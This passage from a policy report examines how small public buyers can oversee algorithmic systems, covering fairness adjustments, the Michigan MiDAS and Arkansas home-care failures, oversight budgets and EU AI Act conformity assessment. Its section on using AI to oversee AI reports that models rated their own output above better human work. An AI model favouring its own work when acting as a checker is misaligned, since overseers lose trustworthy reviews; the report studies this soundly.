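| After closing the gap | 54 of 60 (90%) | at least 14 of 20 | 36 of 40 (90%) | 6 of 10 |

In the second row, the method changes two international students' predictions from "at risk" to "will succeed". The gap between the groups grows from 15 to 20 points, and two struggling students lose their contact with an adviser.

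The third row shows that targeting the right group doesn't solve the problem either. To make the two groups' success predictions equal, the college has to remove nine of its 15 flags on domestic students. At most three of those flags are mistakes, so at least six struggling students drop off the advisers' lists and miss out on help.

The real results followed the same pattern. One of the two methods changed 706 predictions, all for international students, and the share of struggling international students that the system missed rose from 56% to 77%. When the researchers redirected the other method towards domestic students, the gap in predicted success nearly halved, but the share of struggling domestic students that the system missed rose from 44% to 50%.

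The remaining four methods had different problems. One gave successful men and women almost equal chances of a correct prediction, mainly by predicting success for nearly everyone. It missed 84% of struggling women, up from 56%, and 73% of struggling men, up from 41%. Another evened out the groups by flagging about half of all students. A college with 15 advisers and 3,000 new students would have about 100 flagged students per adviser. The last two changed fewer than 3% of predictions.

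McConvey and colleagues use the term *fairness theatre* for adjustments that improve the figures on an institution's dashboard while the errors that affect people stay the same or get worse. A small buyer can guard against this by counting false positives and false negatives in each group before and after any adjustment. If the adjustment has only shifted errors from one group or type to another, the buyer will have to limit what staff use the model for, stop using it, or get the vendor to change it.

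The study covered one college and simulated the constraints. The researchers don't know how closely their replica matches the vendor's model, so the exact percentages may not apply even to the college's own system. They tested their own versions of the six methods, so the rule about group size may not hold for other versions. They also can't tell whether the model was biased in favour of international students or those students really were more likely to finish. The finding most likely to apply elsewhere is that a method that infers who is disadvantaged can get it wrong, and a buyer who sees only a summary figure may never find out.

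### Michigan's fraud findings

The supplier, Fast Enterprises, agreed in 2011 to design and configure MiDAS, which went live in October 2013. A consultancy, CSG Government Solutions, managed the project. But the agency controlled the rules that decided who had committed fraud, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's 2020 opinion in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*. The court called MiDAS "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". When an employer's wage records didn't match a claim, MiDAS sent the claimant a questionnaire. Under the agency's rules, anyone who didn't reply within 10 or 14 days had committed fraud. So had anyone who ticked certain boxes, even if they also said they had made an honest mistake. The agency ordered one claimant to repay $7,095 in benefits and charged her a penalty of $28,380.

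The best count of the harm comes from the state's own review, reported in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (Michigan Talent Investment Agency, 2017). The state reversed 85% of the 40,195 fraud findings that the computer had made alone and 44% of the 22,589 that the computer had referred to an investigator, about 44,000 in total. In most of the reversed cases, the claimants had received money they weren't entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud.

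These figures count cases, and some people had more than one. All the fraud cases from the period involved 49,910 people, but the agency did not say how many of them it cleared. Kim and Kesari's figures of 34,000 and 40,000 people are probably counts of cases too, since 85% of 40,195 is about 34,000. The often-quoted 93% error rate comes from an earlier stage, when the state had reviewed 22,427 cases, according to the Associated Press (2017).

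Appeal judges left the earliest public record of the problem and may have been the first to notice it. In April 2014, seven months after the launch, one of them blamed a fraud finding on a "glitch" in MiDAS. According to a 2021 opinion, *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC* (FindLaw), agency lawyer Stephen Geskey testified that he had advised against the fraud rules and that nobody acted on his advice. The agency's director received updates on the project every week or two but said she was unaware of any "issues" with the system. In August 2015, after staff told her that MiDAS was finding fraud too often, she stopped the automatic fraud findings, which had been running for 22 months.

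Outsiders then forced the state to deal with the old cases. The US Labor Department found in November 2015 that the automatic findings had broken federal rules. To settle a lawsuit, the state agreed to suspend collections and review the findings. FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016) reported that state auditors wanted the agency to explain its accusations better. Over the previous year, the station had broadcast a series of reports on people MiDAS had falsely accused. The state finished reviewing the findings in August 2017, almost four years after the system's launch.

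A monthly sample could have exposed the problem within weeks if the checker had contacted the claimants or read their original replies. A checker who instead applied the same rules as the computer, as staff sometimes did when they made fraud findings themselves, would have approved the same mistakes. The 44% reversal rate for cases with an investigator suggests that a human check can do little good when it applies a faulty rule, although the computer may have referred different kinds of cases to investigators.

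### Arkansas's home-care hours

In January 2016 Arkansas began using an algorithm to decide how many hours of home care each disabled or elderly person in a Medicaid programme would get. Until then nurses had decided this. They still asked each person more than 280 questions, but the algorithm now sorted people into 23 groups, each with a fixed number of hours.

The state used a software company to implement an algorithm that researchers elsewhere had developed. Neither the state's published timeline nor the fullest account of the case, Legal Aid of Arkansas' *ARChoices*, names the company. Legal Aid represented the people who sued, so it is not a neutral source, but many of its figures come from what state officials said in court.

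The state reviewed the programme in May 2016 and found that 47% of recipients, about 4,000 people, had lost hours. Some of these cuts may have been justified, and nobody seems to have established how many were errors. Roughly 100 people had gone to Legal Aid by 2017. Most of them had been receiving at least 40 hours a week and had lost between 20% and 60% of those hours.

The state knew within five months how many people had lost hours, but it took a lawsuit to show what was wrong with the system. Senior officials testified that they did not understand the algorithm and knew of nobody in their department who could explain it. In a federal trial, the state's software and the algorithm's founder produced different results for the same person. The Markup (2020) reports that advocates learned during the litigation that the vendor had implemented the tool incorrectly. The state would have had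 a good chance of catching this before launch if it had asked the founder to work out the right answers for a few dozen cases and compared them with the software's.

A complaints log would also have given an early warning. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported that Legal Aid's lawyer told legislators the organization had received no complaints about care hours before 2016, and then heard from about 175 people. An override count would not have revealed the problem, because nurses could no longer change the hours.

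The courts took much longer. A federal judge ruled in November 2016 that the state had not given recipients proper notice. In a second case, a state court protected only the recipients who had sued, in February 2017. In May 2018, 28 months after the launch, it barred the state from using the algorithm on anyone, according to the Arkansas Department of Human Services' *Court Ordered Information*. The court did so because the state had not properly announced the change when it made the rule, not because it found that the algorithm gave people the wrong hours. The state later issued a new rule, the ban ended, and the state supreme court dismissed the remaining appeal as moot in 2019, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2019).

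Arkansas also lacked a lawful fallback. During the dispute, a federal official told the state that it could not return to letting nurses decide, because the federal government had approved the programme on the basis of an objective assessment tool. Even if somebody had noticed the fault quickly, the state could not have suspended the algorithm and gone back to the old method.

In 2023 the state agreed to pay $460,000 to settle a later lawsuit over cuts to the programme's services, according to Legal Aid of Arkansas.

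### How far outsiders can make up for a weak buyer

Both states had evidence of a problem long before they stopped using their systems. Michigan had the appeal decisions and Geskey's advice, and Arkansas had its own review. A lack of expertise was partly to blame, especially in Arkansas, but neither state seems to have had a rule that required anyone to act on such evidence. A small town can write such a rule even if it can't afford a data scientist.

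These two cases don't show how often buyers fail to oversee their AI systems. A council that spots a fault early and switches the system off will rarely appear in a court record or a newspaper, so the known failures are mostly ones the buyer did not catch in time.

Complaints and appeals are the cheapest safeguard, but they reach only some of the people affected. In Michigan, claimants resolved 4,955 fraud cases through appeals, about 7% of the total. The other 62,784 went unappealed until the state reviewed them. Some claimants said they never saw the accusation. The agency had posted it to an online account they no longer used or mailed it to an old address. Several letters to one claimant came back undeliverable, and the agency did nothing to check that she knew about the findings.

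A court can compel officials to explain a system under oath, which is how the public learned that nobody in the Arkansas department understood the algorithm. But judges decide legal questions, such as whether people received proper notice, and a system can give proper notice of a wrong decision. Lawsuits can also be hard to win. In Michigan, a federal court refused to let the *Cahoo* plaintiffs sue on behalf of everyone affected. In 2023 an appeals court ruled that two supervisors were immune from the four remaining plaintiffs' claims, partly because none had lost money immediately (FindLaw, *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*).

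Auditors can look at all of an agency's records, including those of people who never complained, though they may visit only once every few years. Journalists can move faster if someone contacts them. The Free Press used public records requests to get consultants' reports that mentioned problems with MiDAS's data, when the agency would neither confirm nor deny those problems.

Outside pressure doesn't always work, even for experienced advocates. Deloitte, a consulting firm, runs Michigan's system for deciding who qualifies for Medicaid. A lawyer who helped a disabled woman overturn a denial of coverage said the state had wrongly denied her because of an IT error, KFF Health News reported. WNYC's *Deloitte-run systems denied Medicaid to disabled people* reports that a lawyer at a disability rights group could not get a meeting with state officials to find out what had caused the error. One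 wrongful denial doesn't show how common the error is, but without that meeting the group could not find out whether it affected other people.

Small public bodies probably can't rely on outsiders to catch faults in their AI systems as much as states can. A fault that harms 4,000 people will attract lawyers and reporters, but one that harms 12 people in a town with no local newspaper may not. Faults in a fraud ranking are even harder for outsiders to catch, because the people it flags may not know the ranking exists.

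A town can make it easier for outsiders to notice its mistakes. In its letters, it can disclose that software helped select the claim, explain why in plain words and include a staffed phone number. It can also publish how many claims the model flagged, how many of those flags were wrong and how many decisions the town reversed on appeal. A local advice centre that sees five similar cases could then compare them with the published figures and would know whom to call.

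## What oversight costs a small body

Staffing that phone costs money, as does every other part of overseeing an AI system, and little of that cost appears on the vendor's bill. *Paying for clinical AI* (Natarajan, Stewart and colleagues, 2026) describes an academic health system that offered more than 2,400 clinicians a tool for writing up appointments, with no apparent extra charge per user. The health system still needed a ten-person team to install the tool, train staff and fix problems. That is one support worker for every 240 clinicians. At that ratio, a hospital with 40 clinicians would need only a sixth of a full-time worker, which is too small a post to fill.

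Economic studies give a small buyer little help in budgeting for oversight, so it has to make its own estimate. *AI for Health Care Quality and Patient Safety* (2026), a review, found few formal economic evaluations of health AI and warns that the usual models often omit the cost of continuous monitoring and retraining.

### A budget for one fraud model

Suppose the municipality with 8,000 benefit claims a year pays €50,000 a year for its fraud ranking. An hour of staff time costs €40, about what the European Commission assumes for work in information services, and an hour of a lawyer's or statistician's time costs €120. The model runs for the whole first year. The €50,000 price, the €120 rate and all the hours below are assumptions.

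| Job | Assumed work in the first year | First year | Each later year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying and registering the system | 10 staff hours | €400 | €80 |
| Impact assessment | 40 staff hours, 8 statistician hours | €2,560 | €400 |
| Reviewing the purchase, questioning the vendor | 15 staff hours | €600 | €200 |
| Contract | 20 staff hours, 10 lawyer hours | €2,000 | €0 |
| Local test | 20 staff hours, 40 statistician hours | €5,600 | €1,400 |
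| Training | 6 caseworkers, 4 hours each | €960 | €320 |
| Checking flagged claims | 400 claims, 15 minutes each | €4,000 | €4,000 |
| Monitoring | 160 staff hours | €6,400 | €6,400 |
| Total | 389 staff hours, 58 outside hours | €22,520 | €12,800 |

Later years take less time, about 290 staff hours and 10 statistician hours, mainly because the municipality only has to update the impact assessment and run a smaller version of the test.

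The hours for the local test are based on an audit at Stanford, where researchers checked two models that identify patients who should discuss end-of-life care with a doctor. According to Scientific American, the audit took 115 hours of work over eight to ten months, which is nearly 60 hours per model. *Considerations in the reliability and fairness audits of predictive models* reports that the researchers got their data by asking doctors whether they would be surprised if particular patients died within a set period. They collected 982 answers and offered most of the doctors chocolates as an incentive.

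That modest effort revealed a worrying disparity in Epic's model. Among cancer inpatients whose doctors would not have been surprised if they died within a year, the model flagged 28 of 105 overall, but only 2 of the 22 recorded as Hispanic or Latino and of "other" race. Several other apparent differences were inconclusive because they involved fewer than ten patients. The municipality might need more hours than Stanford, which already had a research database and people who knew how to use it.

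A Canadian estimate is of a similar order of magnitude. *FLARE* (2026) estimates that developing an AI tool to find blocked arteries on brain scans would require test data costing about 8,800 Canadian dollars and training data costing about 21,100. A hospital that buys a finished product would need only the test data. The researchers meant the figures to illustrate their method, not to be exact.

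Monitoring is the largest item. It includes checking 20 sampled decisions a month at half an hour each, reviewing complaints and overrides for two hours a month, and retesting the system for eight hours after each of two updates a year. Half an hour may be too little if the checker has to contact the claimant, as the Michigan case suggests. If each sampled decision took an hour, each flagged claim took 30 minutes and outside experts charged €200 an hour, the first-year total would be about €36,000.

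Cutting routine checks would be risky. One such check at the University of Pennsylvania Health System found that a model predicting cancer patients' chances of dying had become 7 percentage points worse during the pandemic, according to KFF Health News' *Health Care AI, Intended To Save Money*.

The impact assessment is the hardest item to estimate, because the EU duty does not apply yet.

### How the total compares with the price

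Oversight would add 45% to the vendor's bill in the first year and 26% in later years. If we also assume the municipality spends €1 million a year on technology, oversight would take 2.3% of that budget in the first year and 1.3% in later years. Only €6,960 of the first-year total goes to outsiders. The rest pays for staff time equal to about a quarter of a full-time post, probably spread over several people who already have other work. *Hidden labor, monitoring, and exit burdens after hospital operational AI deployment*, a 2026 study of hospitals, warns that treating monitoring as general IT overhead can hide whether staff are able to take it on without cutting other services.

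Hospital technology budgets also leave little room for oversight. *Why AI Is Good for Our Health but May Hurt Our Wallets* (Jain, Cheatham and colleagues, 2024) puts US spending on health IT at about $46 billion, which also has to cover hardware, cybersecurity and IT salaries. The paper, one of whose two lead authors works for a venture capital firm, suggests that the budgets available for AI tools "might be missing a zero or two". The same budgets pay the people who would do the oversight.

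Most oversight costs do not depend on what the vendor charges. If the fraud model cost €10,000 a year, overseeing it would cost more than twice that in the first year. By contrast, *Value of AI in Critical Care Using Real-World Evidence* (2026) uses a developer's estimate of about $890 for each intensive-care admission that an AI system monitors. A unit with 500 admissions a year would pay about $445,000, and a few hundred hours of oversight would add little to that. A body that sets its oversight budget as a fixed percentage of the price will therefore spend too little on cheap systems, which can do as much harm as expensive ones.

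The cost of oversight can also change whether a purchase is worthwhile. Suppose investigators find 60 fraudulent claims a year without the model and 100 with it. Each extra case costs €1,250 to find if only the vendor's bill is counted, and €1,570 if oversight in later years is included. If the municipality recovers an average of €1,400 per case, the model loses money in those years, even though the recoveries exceed the vendor's bill.

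### What the vendor spends on compliance

Vendors' costs under the EU AI Act are still forecasts. When the Commission proposed the Act in 2021, it expected providers to spend about €6,000 to €7,000 on meeting the requirements for an average high-risk system worth €170,000, and another €3,000 to €7,500 on verification. It expected users to spend €5,000 to €8,000 a year on human oversight. The municipality spends somewhat more than that, €10,400 a year, on checking flags and monitoring.

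*Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a European Parliament briefing, reports that the Commission put a company's maximum compliance costs at €10,000 in 2021, but has since said that several of its estimates could be too low. The maximum assumed that the company already followed standard business procedures. A study for the Commission estimated that a company with no quality management system would spend €193,000 to €330,000 setting one up and about €71,400 a year maintaining it.

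Costs could rise further without technical standards, because companies would have to work out for themselves how to comply. In September 2025 the Commission surveyed companies that had pledged to meet parts of the Act early. A fifth expected their compliance costs to be at least 80% higher without standards, and the Commission used the survey to estimate an average increase of 34%. That would raise the top 2021 figures for compliance and verification from €17,500 to about €23,450. The survey is weak evidence because only 44 companies responded, and nearly half had more than 750 employees.

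The cost of the conformity assessment depends on who carries it out. The provider of a benefits model can do it internally. A hospital alert that counts as a medical device will often need to be assessed by a *notified body*, an independent organisation authorised to do this work, and the provider has to pay its fees.

The 2026 amendments will probably save providers less than the Commission estimated. Niestadt cites a figure of up to €429.5 million a year for the original proposal. More than half of that, €222.75 million, came from removing the duty to ensure AI literacy among staff, but the final law only softened that duty. The Commission calculated this part of the saving by assuming €1,000 for each company that uses AI, so it did not count town halls.

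### How these costs reach the buyer

A vendor can spread its compliance costs over all its customers. If it had to build a quality management system from nothing and all the highest estimates were right, it would spend about €710,000 over five years on that system and on making one product comply with the rules.

| Customers | Cost per customer per year | Share of a €50,000 price |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | €1,400 | 3% |
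| 20 | €7,100 | 14% |
| 5 | €28,400 | 57% |

The vendor with 100 customers could raise its price slightly and few would notice, but the vendor with five would have to charge far more, accept a loss or leave the market. The smaller vendor would also have a strong reason to claim the exemption for systems that pose no significant risk.

This is close to the worst case, because a vendor can use one quality management system for several products, and many vendors already have one. A vendor that had to recover only the €23,450 would need about €940 a year from each of five customers. The rules are therefore most likely to drive out small vendors that are new to regulated markets. If they leave, the remaining vendors will face less competition, and prices could rise by more than the cost of compliance.

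Vendors can also recover their costs in ways that make oversight harder. Some health AI contracts pay the vendor a share of the money it saves the customer. Jain and colleagues cite a ProPublica investigation of an algorithm that could be adjusted to deny more care and was offered with a promise of saving $3 for every $1 spent. A town that paid its fraud-detection vendor a share of recovered benefits would give the vendor a reason to flag more families. Natarajan and colleagues add that a hospital may compensate a vendor partly with data, by letting it train new products on patients' records. A low price can therefore leave out part of what the hospital gives the vendor.

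Another reason usage charges are hard to predict is that the vendor defines the billing unit. Microsoft's Dragon Copilot, which writes clinical notes, costs $0.25 per session on one of its plans. Natarajan and colleagues note that an outpatient visit counts as one session, while a hospital stay may count as several. They recommend that contracts require vendors to disclose any change in prices or in how they define the unit.

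### Costs per product, per buyer and per case

Some oversight work gives the same answer for every customer of a product, some has to be done in each place, and some recurs with every case. The municipality's first-year budget divides roughly as follows:

| The cost arises once per | Work | First year |
|---|---|---|
| Product | Questioning the vendor, drafting contract terms, analysing the model's general risks, retesting after updates | €4,200 |
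| Buyer | The rest of the impact assessment, the local test, registration, training, monthly samples, complaints | €14,320 |
| Case | Checking flagged claims | €4,000 |

The provider's conformity assessment also belongs in the first row, and the law already has the provider do it once for everybody.

Less than a fifth of the municipality's costs are in that row, so sharing product-level work would not make oversight cheap. But it would save the hours that a small body finds hardest to supply. If the statistician spends 30 of the 40 testing hours on an analysis that any customer of the same model could reuse, 48 of the 58 outside hours could be shared. Each municipality would still have to supply its own data and find out what happened to its claimants.

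Costs per case grow with use, and sharing does not reduce them. They matter more for a hospital. At five alerts a day and ten minutes each, nurses would spend about 300 hours a year checking a deterioration alert. At €40 an hour, that is about €12,000, three times what the municipality spends on checking flags. The hospital might count this work as ordinary nursing rather than oversight, but it needs the nurses' time either way. A better model could reduce the number of checks.

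### Using AI to oversee AI

AI models can compare a contract with a template, write the code for a test and look for patterns in logs. This should lower some of the costs of oversight, but the evidence so far comes from developers and researchers, not from towns or courts that have used AI to check a vendor's system.

The computing for an audit can cost almost nothing. *An autonomous agent for auditing and improving the reliability of clinical AI* (2025) presents ModelAuditor, a tool built on one of Anthropic's models. It simulates changes in the data that a clinical model receives, measures how they affect its performance and writes a report. In the developers' experiments, an audit cost less than $0.50 and took five to ten minutes on a laptop. However, the auditor needs cases with known outcomes and has to be able to run the model, which a vendor may not allow. Software also could not have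 supplied the 982 answers that Stanford got from its doctors.

Tools that read documents can save time but may miss things. Conteh and colleagues cite a compliance tool that found 91% of required actions and 86% of deadlines. At that rate, it would miss about three deadlines in a contract with 20. A clerk can quickly check the 17 it found against the clauses, but would have to read the whole contract to find the others. Such a tool is therefore better for locating an audit clause than for confirming that a contract contains nothing harmful.

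Epoch AI, a research group, has tested how well leading models do its staff's work, which includes graphic design and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported in October that the best models averaged 65% on Epoch's grading scheme. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models in November. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, but no model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. On research tasks, the models tended to rely on their first attempt and struggled to pick out the key findings.

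Epoch's standard is demanding for a small town. The town has no Epoch researcher to do the work instead, so it should compare the AI's analysis with having no analysis at all. By that comparison, a model that writes correct code for counting false alarms by group is already a big help. But the town may have nobody who can spot the mistakes an Epoch researcher would catch, and a confidently worded report with the wrong key finding could be worse than no report. The town would be safer using AI for work that a clerk can verify. For example, the clerk could have the AI quote the clause it relies on, or count 20 cases by hand and compare the totals.

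Hong also found that models ranked their own output above better work by people. This could be a problem for a court that asks a chatbot to check drafts from a tool like Learned Hand's, because the same model might have written them. The court should at least use a model from a different company.

If AI halved the time needed for the impact assessment, the vendor review, the contract and the local test, the municipality's first-year costs would fall from €22,520 to €17,140, not counting the cost of the AI or of checking its work. In later years they would fall only from €12,800 to €11,800, because most of the work in those years is checking what happened to individual families. An AI could summarise their files, but a caseworker would still have to phone a claimant whose file is wrong. According to Scientific American, experts told KFF Health News that hospitals could have one AI monitor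 another while a data specialist watched both, but acknowledged that this would cost even more.

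## Moving more of the work to vendors

About €4,200 of the municipality's first-year oversight budget pays for work that gives the same answer for every customer of the fraud model. If 50 municipalities each do that work, they spend €210,000 in total. The vendor could do it once and spread the cost among them.

The vendor also knows more than any buyer because it has the training data, the code and every customer's complaints. It can also get information from its suppliers. Article 25 of the AI Act, which the European Union amended in July 2026, requires the provider of a high-risk system and the company whose model it builds on to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. A court that uses the finished drafting tool has no such agreement with the maker of the language model.

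Usually only the vendor can correct a fault at its source. Researchers who adjusted a college's predictions from outside had little success, whereas Epic could rebuild its own sepsis model. But a correction helps only the customers who install it, and some health care organisations were still using Epic's first version almost three years after the second came out.

Small buyers would probably gain most from moving work to vendors. In *Human-centered AI in healthcare teams*, Changaris and Niameh (2026) reviewed research on clinical AI and found that the costs of introducing and monitoring it fall heavily on health systems, which could widen the gap between rich and poor providers. A vendor that took over some of the monitoring would charge for it, but a rural clinic would share that cost with the vendor's other customers instead of paying for the work alone.

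### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that whoever could have avoided an accident most cheaply should bear its cost. That party then has a reason to prevent any accident that would cost less to prevent than to compensate.

Suppose the fraud model treats irregular working hours as a sign of fraud. The vendor could retrain it for €30,000. Otherwise each of the 50 municipalities would have to spend €4,000 over the life of its contract rechecking the affected families, or €200,000 in total, so the vendor should retrain the model. If the vendor had only five customers, rechecking would cost €20,000 in total, less than retraining.

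Suppose the municipality stores some claimants' replies in an archive the model can't read, as happened in Michigan. The municipality could forward the replies for a few hundred euros, while the vendor would have to inspect every customer's mailroom to find the problem.

Stricter duties for vendors would probably have done more good in Arkansas than in Michigan, the sites of the best-known failures. The vendor in Arkansas could have caught its faulty version of the home-care algorithm before delivery, but in Michigan the agency itself could have prevented much of the harm by changing its fraud rules.

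Calabresi's argument depends on somebody having to pay for the harm. A false accusation of fraud mostly harms the family, so neither the vendor nor the municipality has much financial reason to prevent it unless a law or contract gives them one.

### How the EU checks a system before sale

The AI Act makes providers check their own products mainly through the conformity assessment. For most high-risk systems that public bodies buy, the provider does the whole assessment itself under a procedure called *internal control*. The provider checks that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements, compares its technical documentation with the rules for high-risk systems, and confirms that its design process and monitoring plan match that documentation. It then signs a declaration of conformity and adds the CE mark, the label on products that meet EU rules.

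Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, worked out which procedure applies to which system. For typical public purchases the result is roughly this:

| System | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Benefits fraud model, court drafting tool, reoffending score | The provider |
| Facial recognition | The provider, if it fully applies the EU's recognised standards; otherwise an outside body |
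| Deterioration alert that counts as a medical device | Usually a notified body, under the medical device rules |

According to Zenner (2024), the market surveillance authority takes the place of the notified body if the police or an immigration authority will use the facial recognition system. Makers of the lowest-risk medical devices can assess their own products, but a deterioration alert is unlikely to qualify for this, because software that informs treatment decisions falls into the highest class if a wrong decision could kill the patient.

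A notified body examines the provider's quality management system and technical documentation, can test the system, and returns for later audits. Internal control is a single assessment with no outside follow-up. Jacobs and colleagues, who work for Germany's accreditation body, criticised the original Act for letting some products pass without an audit of the maker's quality system. They also warned that the Commission's proposed correction could let others pass without anyone examining the AI system. The final text of July 2026 requires both checks for products such as medical devices.

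An outside body will therefore usually review a hospital's alert before it is sold, but not a benefits model that could cost a family its income. If the EU wanted to shift more work away from small public buyers, it could start by requiring an independent assessment of benefits models.

### What a completed assessment tells the buyer

By putting a CE mark on a benefits model, the vendor declares that the model complies and accepts responsibility for that declaration. A national authority can demand the supporting documents and penalise the vendor if the model doesn't comply. This gives the municipality some protection even if it never reads the documents.

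The municipality still doesn't know whether the model's errors are acceptable. The draft European standard on risk management requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but "does not specify acceptable risk levels", according to *AI Risk Management*, a page from the German standards institute DIN. A vendor could set a limit of six false accusations for each real case of fraud, meet it and declare the model compliant, even though the municipality had set its limit at three.

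The assessment also can't show how the model will perform on the municipality's claimants, or whether caseworkers will check its flags properly. Even for the product itself, Jacobs and colleagues warn that a completed procedure often does not prove that a system meets every mandatory safety requirement.

A reviewer can learn more from the assessment by asking which version of the system it covered, which standards the vendor applied, what error limits the vendor set and whether anyone outside the company took part. The version matters because a substantial modification requires a new assessment.

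### How ready the EU is in late 2026

A *harmonised standard* is a technical standard that the EU has formally recognised as a way to meet a law's requirements. Vendors that follow one can presume they comply with the matching part of the Act. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists ten areas in which the Commission has asked for such standards, including accuracy, data quality and human oversight.

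Only one standard was ready by 21 October 2026, according to the latest update of the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025). The standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, had missed deadlines in April and August 2025. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that they then asked a small group of experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts, aiming to have the standards available by the end of 2026. Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, lists 18 published standards from the responsible committee and 35 in development, but most of the 18 do not give vendors the legal presumption of conformity.

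The one harmonised standard covers the provider's quality management system and took effect on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. It deals with how a company organises its work, so a vendor could follow it and still sell a model that flags too many innocent families. For buyers, CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) therefore goes too far when it says the standard "changes everything".

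Without the standards, the vendor of a benefits model can still assess it, but has to interpret the requirements on its own. Two vendors may interpret them differently, which makes their declarations hard to compare. The effect is greater for facial recognition, because a provider without standards to apply can't choose internal control.

*Who Oversees AI in the EU?* found that most member states were also behind schedule in naming their national authorities a week before the August 2025 deadline.

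Hospitals also depend on notified bodies being ready. Those that already assess medical devices can also assess the AI in them, provided that earlier checks on the bodies covered certain requirements such as independence. They must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. The preamble to the amendments describes their interim power as lasting 18 months, so a body still waiting for designation might have to stop about six months before the rules for medical devices take effect. Team-NB, which represents medical-device notified bodies, warned in May 2026 that the designations and assessments were unlikely to be finished in time and predicted bottlenecks. Its members have an interest in a slower timetable, but they also know how many assessments they can handle. A hospital should ask its vendor which notified body will do the assessment and when.

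### Why somebody has to check the vendor's results

The main objection to relying on vendors is that they may lose sales if they report bad results. Most vendors that filled in the AI FactSheet gave no performance results. A vendor can also claim the exemption for systems that pose no significant risk. Niestadt describes the Commission's proposal to stop requiring vendors to register such systems. The final law kept a shorter version of the requirement, so a buyer can at least look up whether a vendor has claimed the exemption.

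**Mandatory disclosure** would make it illegal for vendors to withhold performance figures. The Act already requires a high-risk system's instructions to state its accuracy and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups. But until a standard sets how accuracy is measured, vendors can choose a measure that flatters their system. A stricter rule could require them to report error counts for each group and the source of the test cases, but they could still choose easy cases.

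Vendors' disclosures are more useful if an expert reads them. Since July 2026, the Act has let public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality regulators, request documents through the market surveillance authority, which can get them from the vendor. A town that suspects discrimination but can't interpret the vendor's figures could take its concerns to one of these bodies.

**Independent testing at the vendor's expense** would stop vendors from choosing the test cases, as long as they don't choose the tester. Jacobs and colleagues note that scholars have criticised the EU's system for relying on private assessors who have contracts with the companies they assess. An assessor that fails too many products may lose customers.

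The July 2026 amendments contain a better arrangement. The EU's AI Office supervises certain systems, such as those whose provider also made the underlying general-purpose model. If one of these systems needs an outside assessment, the Commission appoints a notified body to act on its behalf, and the provider pays. This won't apply to an ordinary benefits model, because its provider can assess it through internal control, but a government could copy the arrangement. If an independent test cost €40,000, a vendor with 50 customers could recover the cost by charging each €800, but a vendor with five would have to charge €8,000, so the government might have to subsidise tests of less popular products.

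**Liability** would make the vendor pay for harm after it happens. Jacobs and colleagues note that the CE mark does not protect a provider from product liability. The EU's new Product Liability Directive expressly covers software and applies to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. It covers injury and property damage, so a patient harmed by a faulty alert may have a claim. The vendor will probably argue that the doctors should have noticed the illness. The directive does not cover purely financial losses, such as benefits withheld after a false fraud flag. A family who lost benefits this way would have to rely on other laws, and might find it easier to sue the municipality than the vendor.

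Even where people can sue, few may do so. Suppose a fault in the fraud model costs 500 families €500 each, or €250,000 in total, and the vendor could correct it for €30,000. In Michigan, claimants resolved about 7% of fraud cases through appeals. If only 7% of these families claimed compensation, the vendor would pay €17,500, less than the correction would cost. Liability is therefore a weak safeguard against harms that people don't notice or can't trace to a model.

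A contract can fill some of this gap by making the vendor reimburse the municipality for every wrong decision caused by a fault in the model, whether or not the family complains. The municipality would then have a reason to look for errors. But a large vendor will probably insist on a cap on these payments, and a small one may not have the money to pay.

### What a vendor can't know or decide

A vendor can't tell from its own tests how a model will perform in a town it has never studied. But it can make local testing much easier by supplying software that runs on the town's own computers, compares the scores with investigators' findings and produces the table of errors. A clerk could count 20 cases by hand to check that the software works.

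A vendor can also combine results from many customers. The Act requires providers to monitor their high-risk systems after sale, and the Commission must publish guidance and a template for the monitoring plan by September 2027. Suppose 50 towns each confirm ten fraudulent claims a year, and the model catches about 80% of them. An estimate of that rate from one town's cases would have a margin of error of about 25 percentage points, but combining all 500 cases would reduce it to 3.5. The towns could protect claimants' privacy by sending counts instead of files. Their contracts should entitle them to see the combined results, because the vendor might otherwise not disclose poor ones. The combined results could still look good even if the model failed in one town.

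A public body remains legally answerable for its decisions whatever the vendor does, as the Bridges ruling on police facial recognition showed. But it can be answerable without doing all the technical work itself. A council, for example, is responsible for the lifts in its town hall and pays an engineer to inspect them. The council needs a report it can understand and the power to take a lift out of service.

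A council can't delegate inspection to the vendor, just as a lift inspector should not work for the manufacturer. A council that uses a fraud model must also decide how many innocent families it is willing to investigate, and a vendor has no authority to make that choice for the town's residents. Lift safety involves no comparable decision, because nobody has to set an acceptable number of falling lifts.

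### Sorting the jobs

A vendor can safely take on a task if the buyer would soon notice that it had done the task badly. For example, a clerk can see whether this month's logs have arrived. If the vendor could benefit from poor work that nobody would notice, somebody else has to check it. Tasks that depend on the buyer's own records, staff or legal powers have to stay with the buyer. Most oversight jobs contain some of each:

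| Job | Vendor can do | Vendor can do if somebody checks | Buyer must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting legal duties | Write instructions, register the product | Decide whether the system is high-risk, list its general risks | Describe its own procedure and the people affected |
| Reviewing purchases | Keep new AI features off until the buyer approves them | List the AI in each product | Approve or refuse each use |
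| Questioning the vendor | Fill in a standard form | Report errors by group | Decide which errors are acceptable |
| Contracting | Offer terms on logs and data export | Propose a performance floor | Agree the terms |
| Testing | Supply test software | Test each version | Find out what happened in its own cases |
| Reviewing outputs | Link each statement to its source | Pick out uncertain cases | Read the file and decide |
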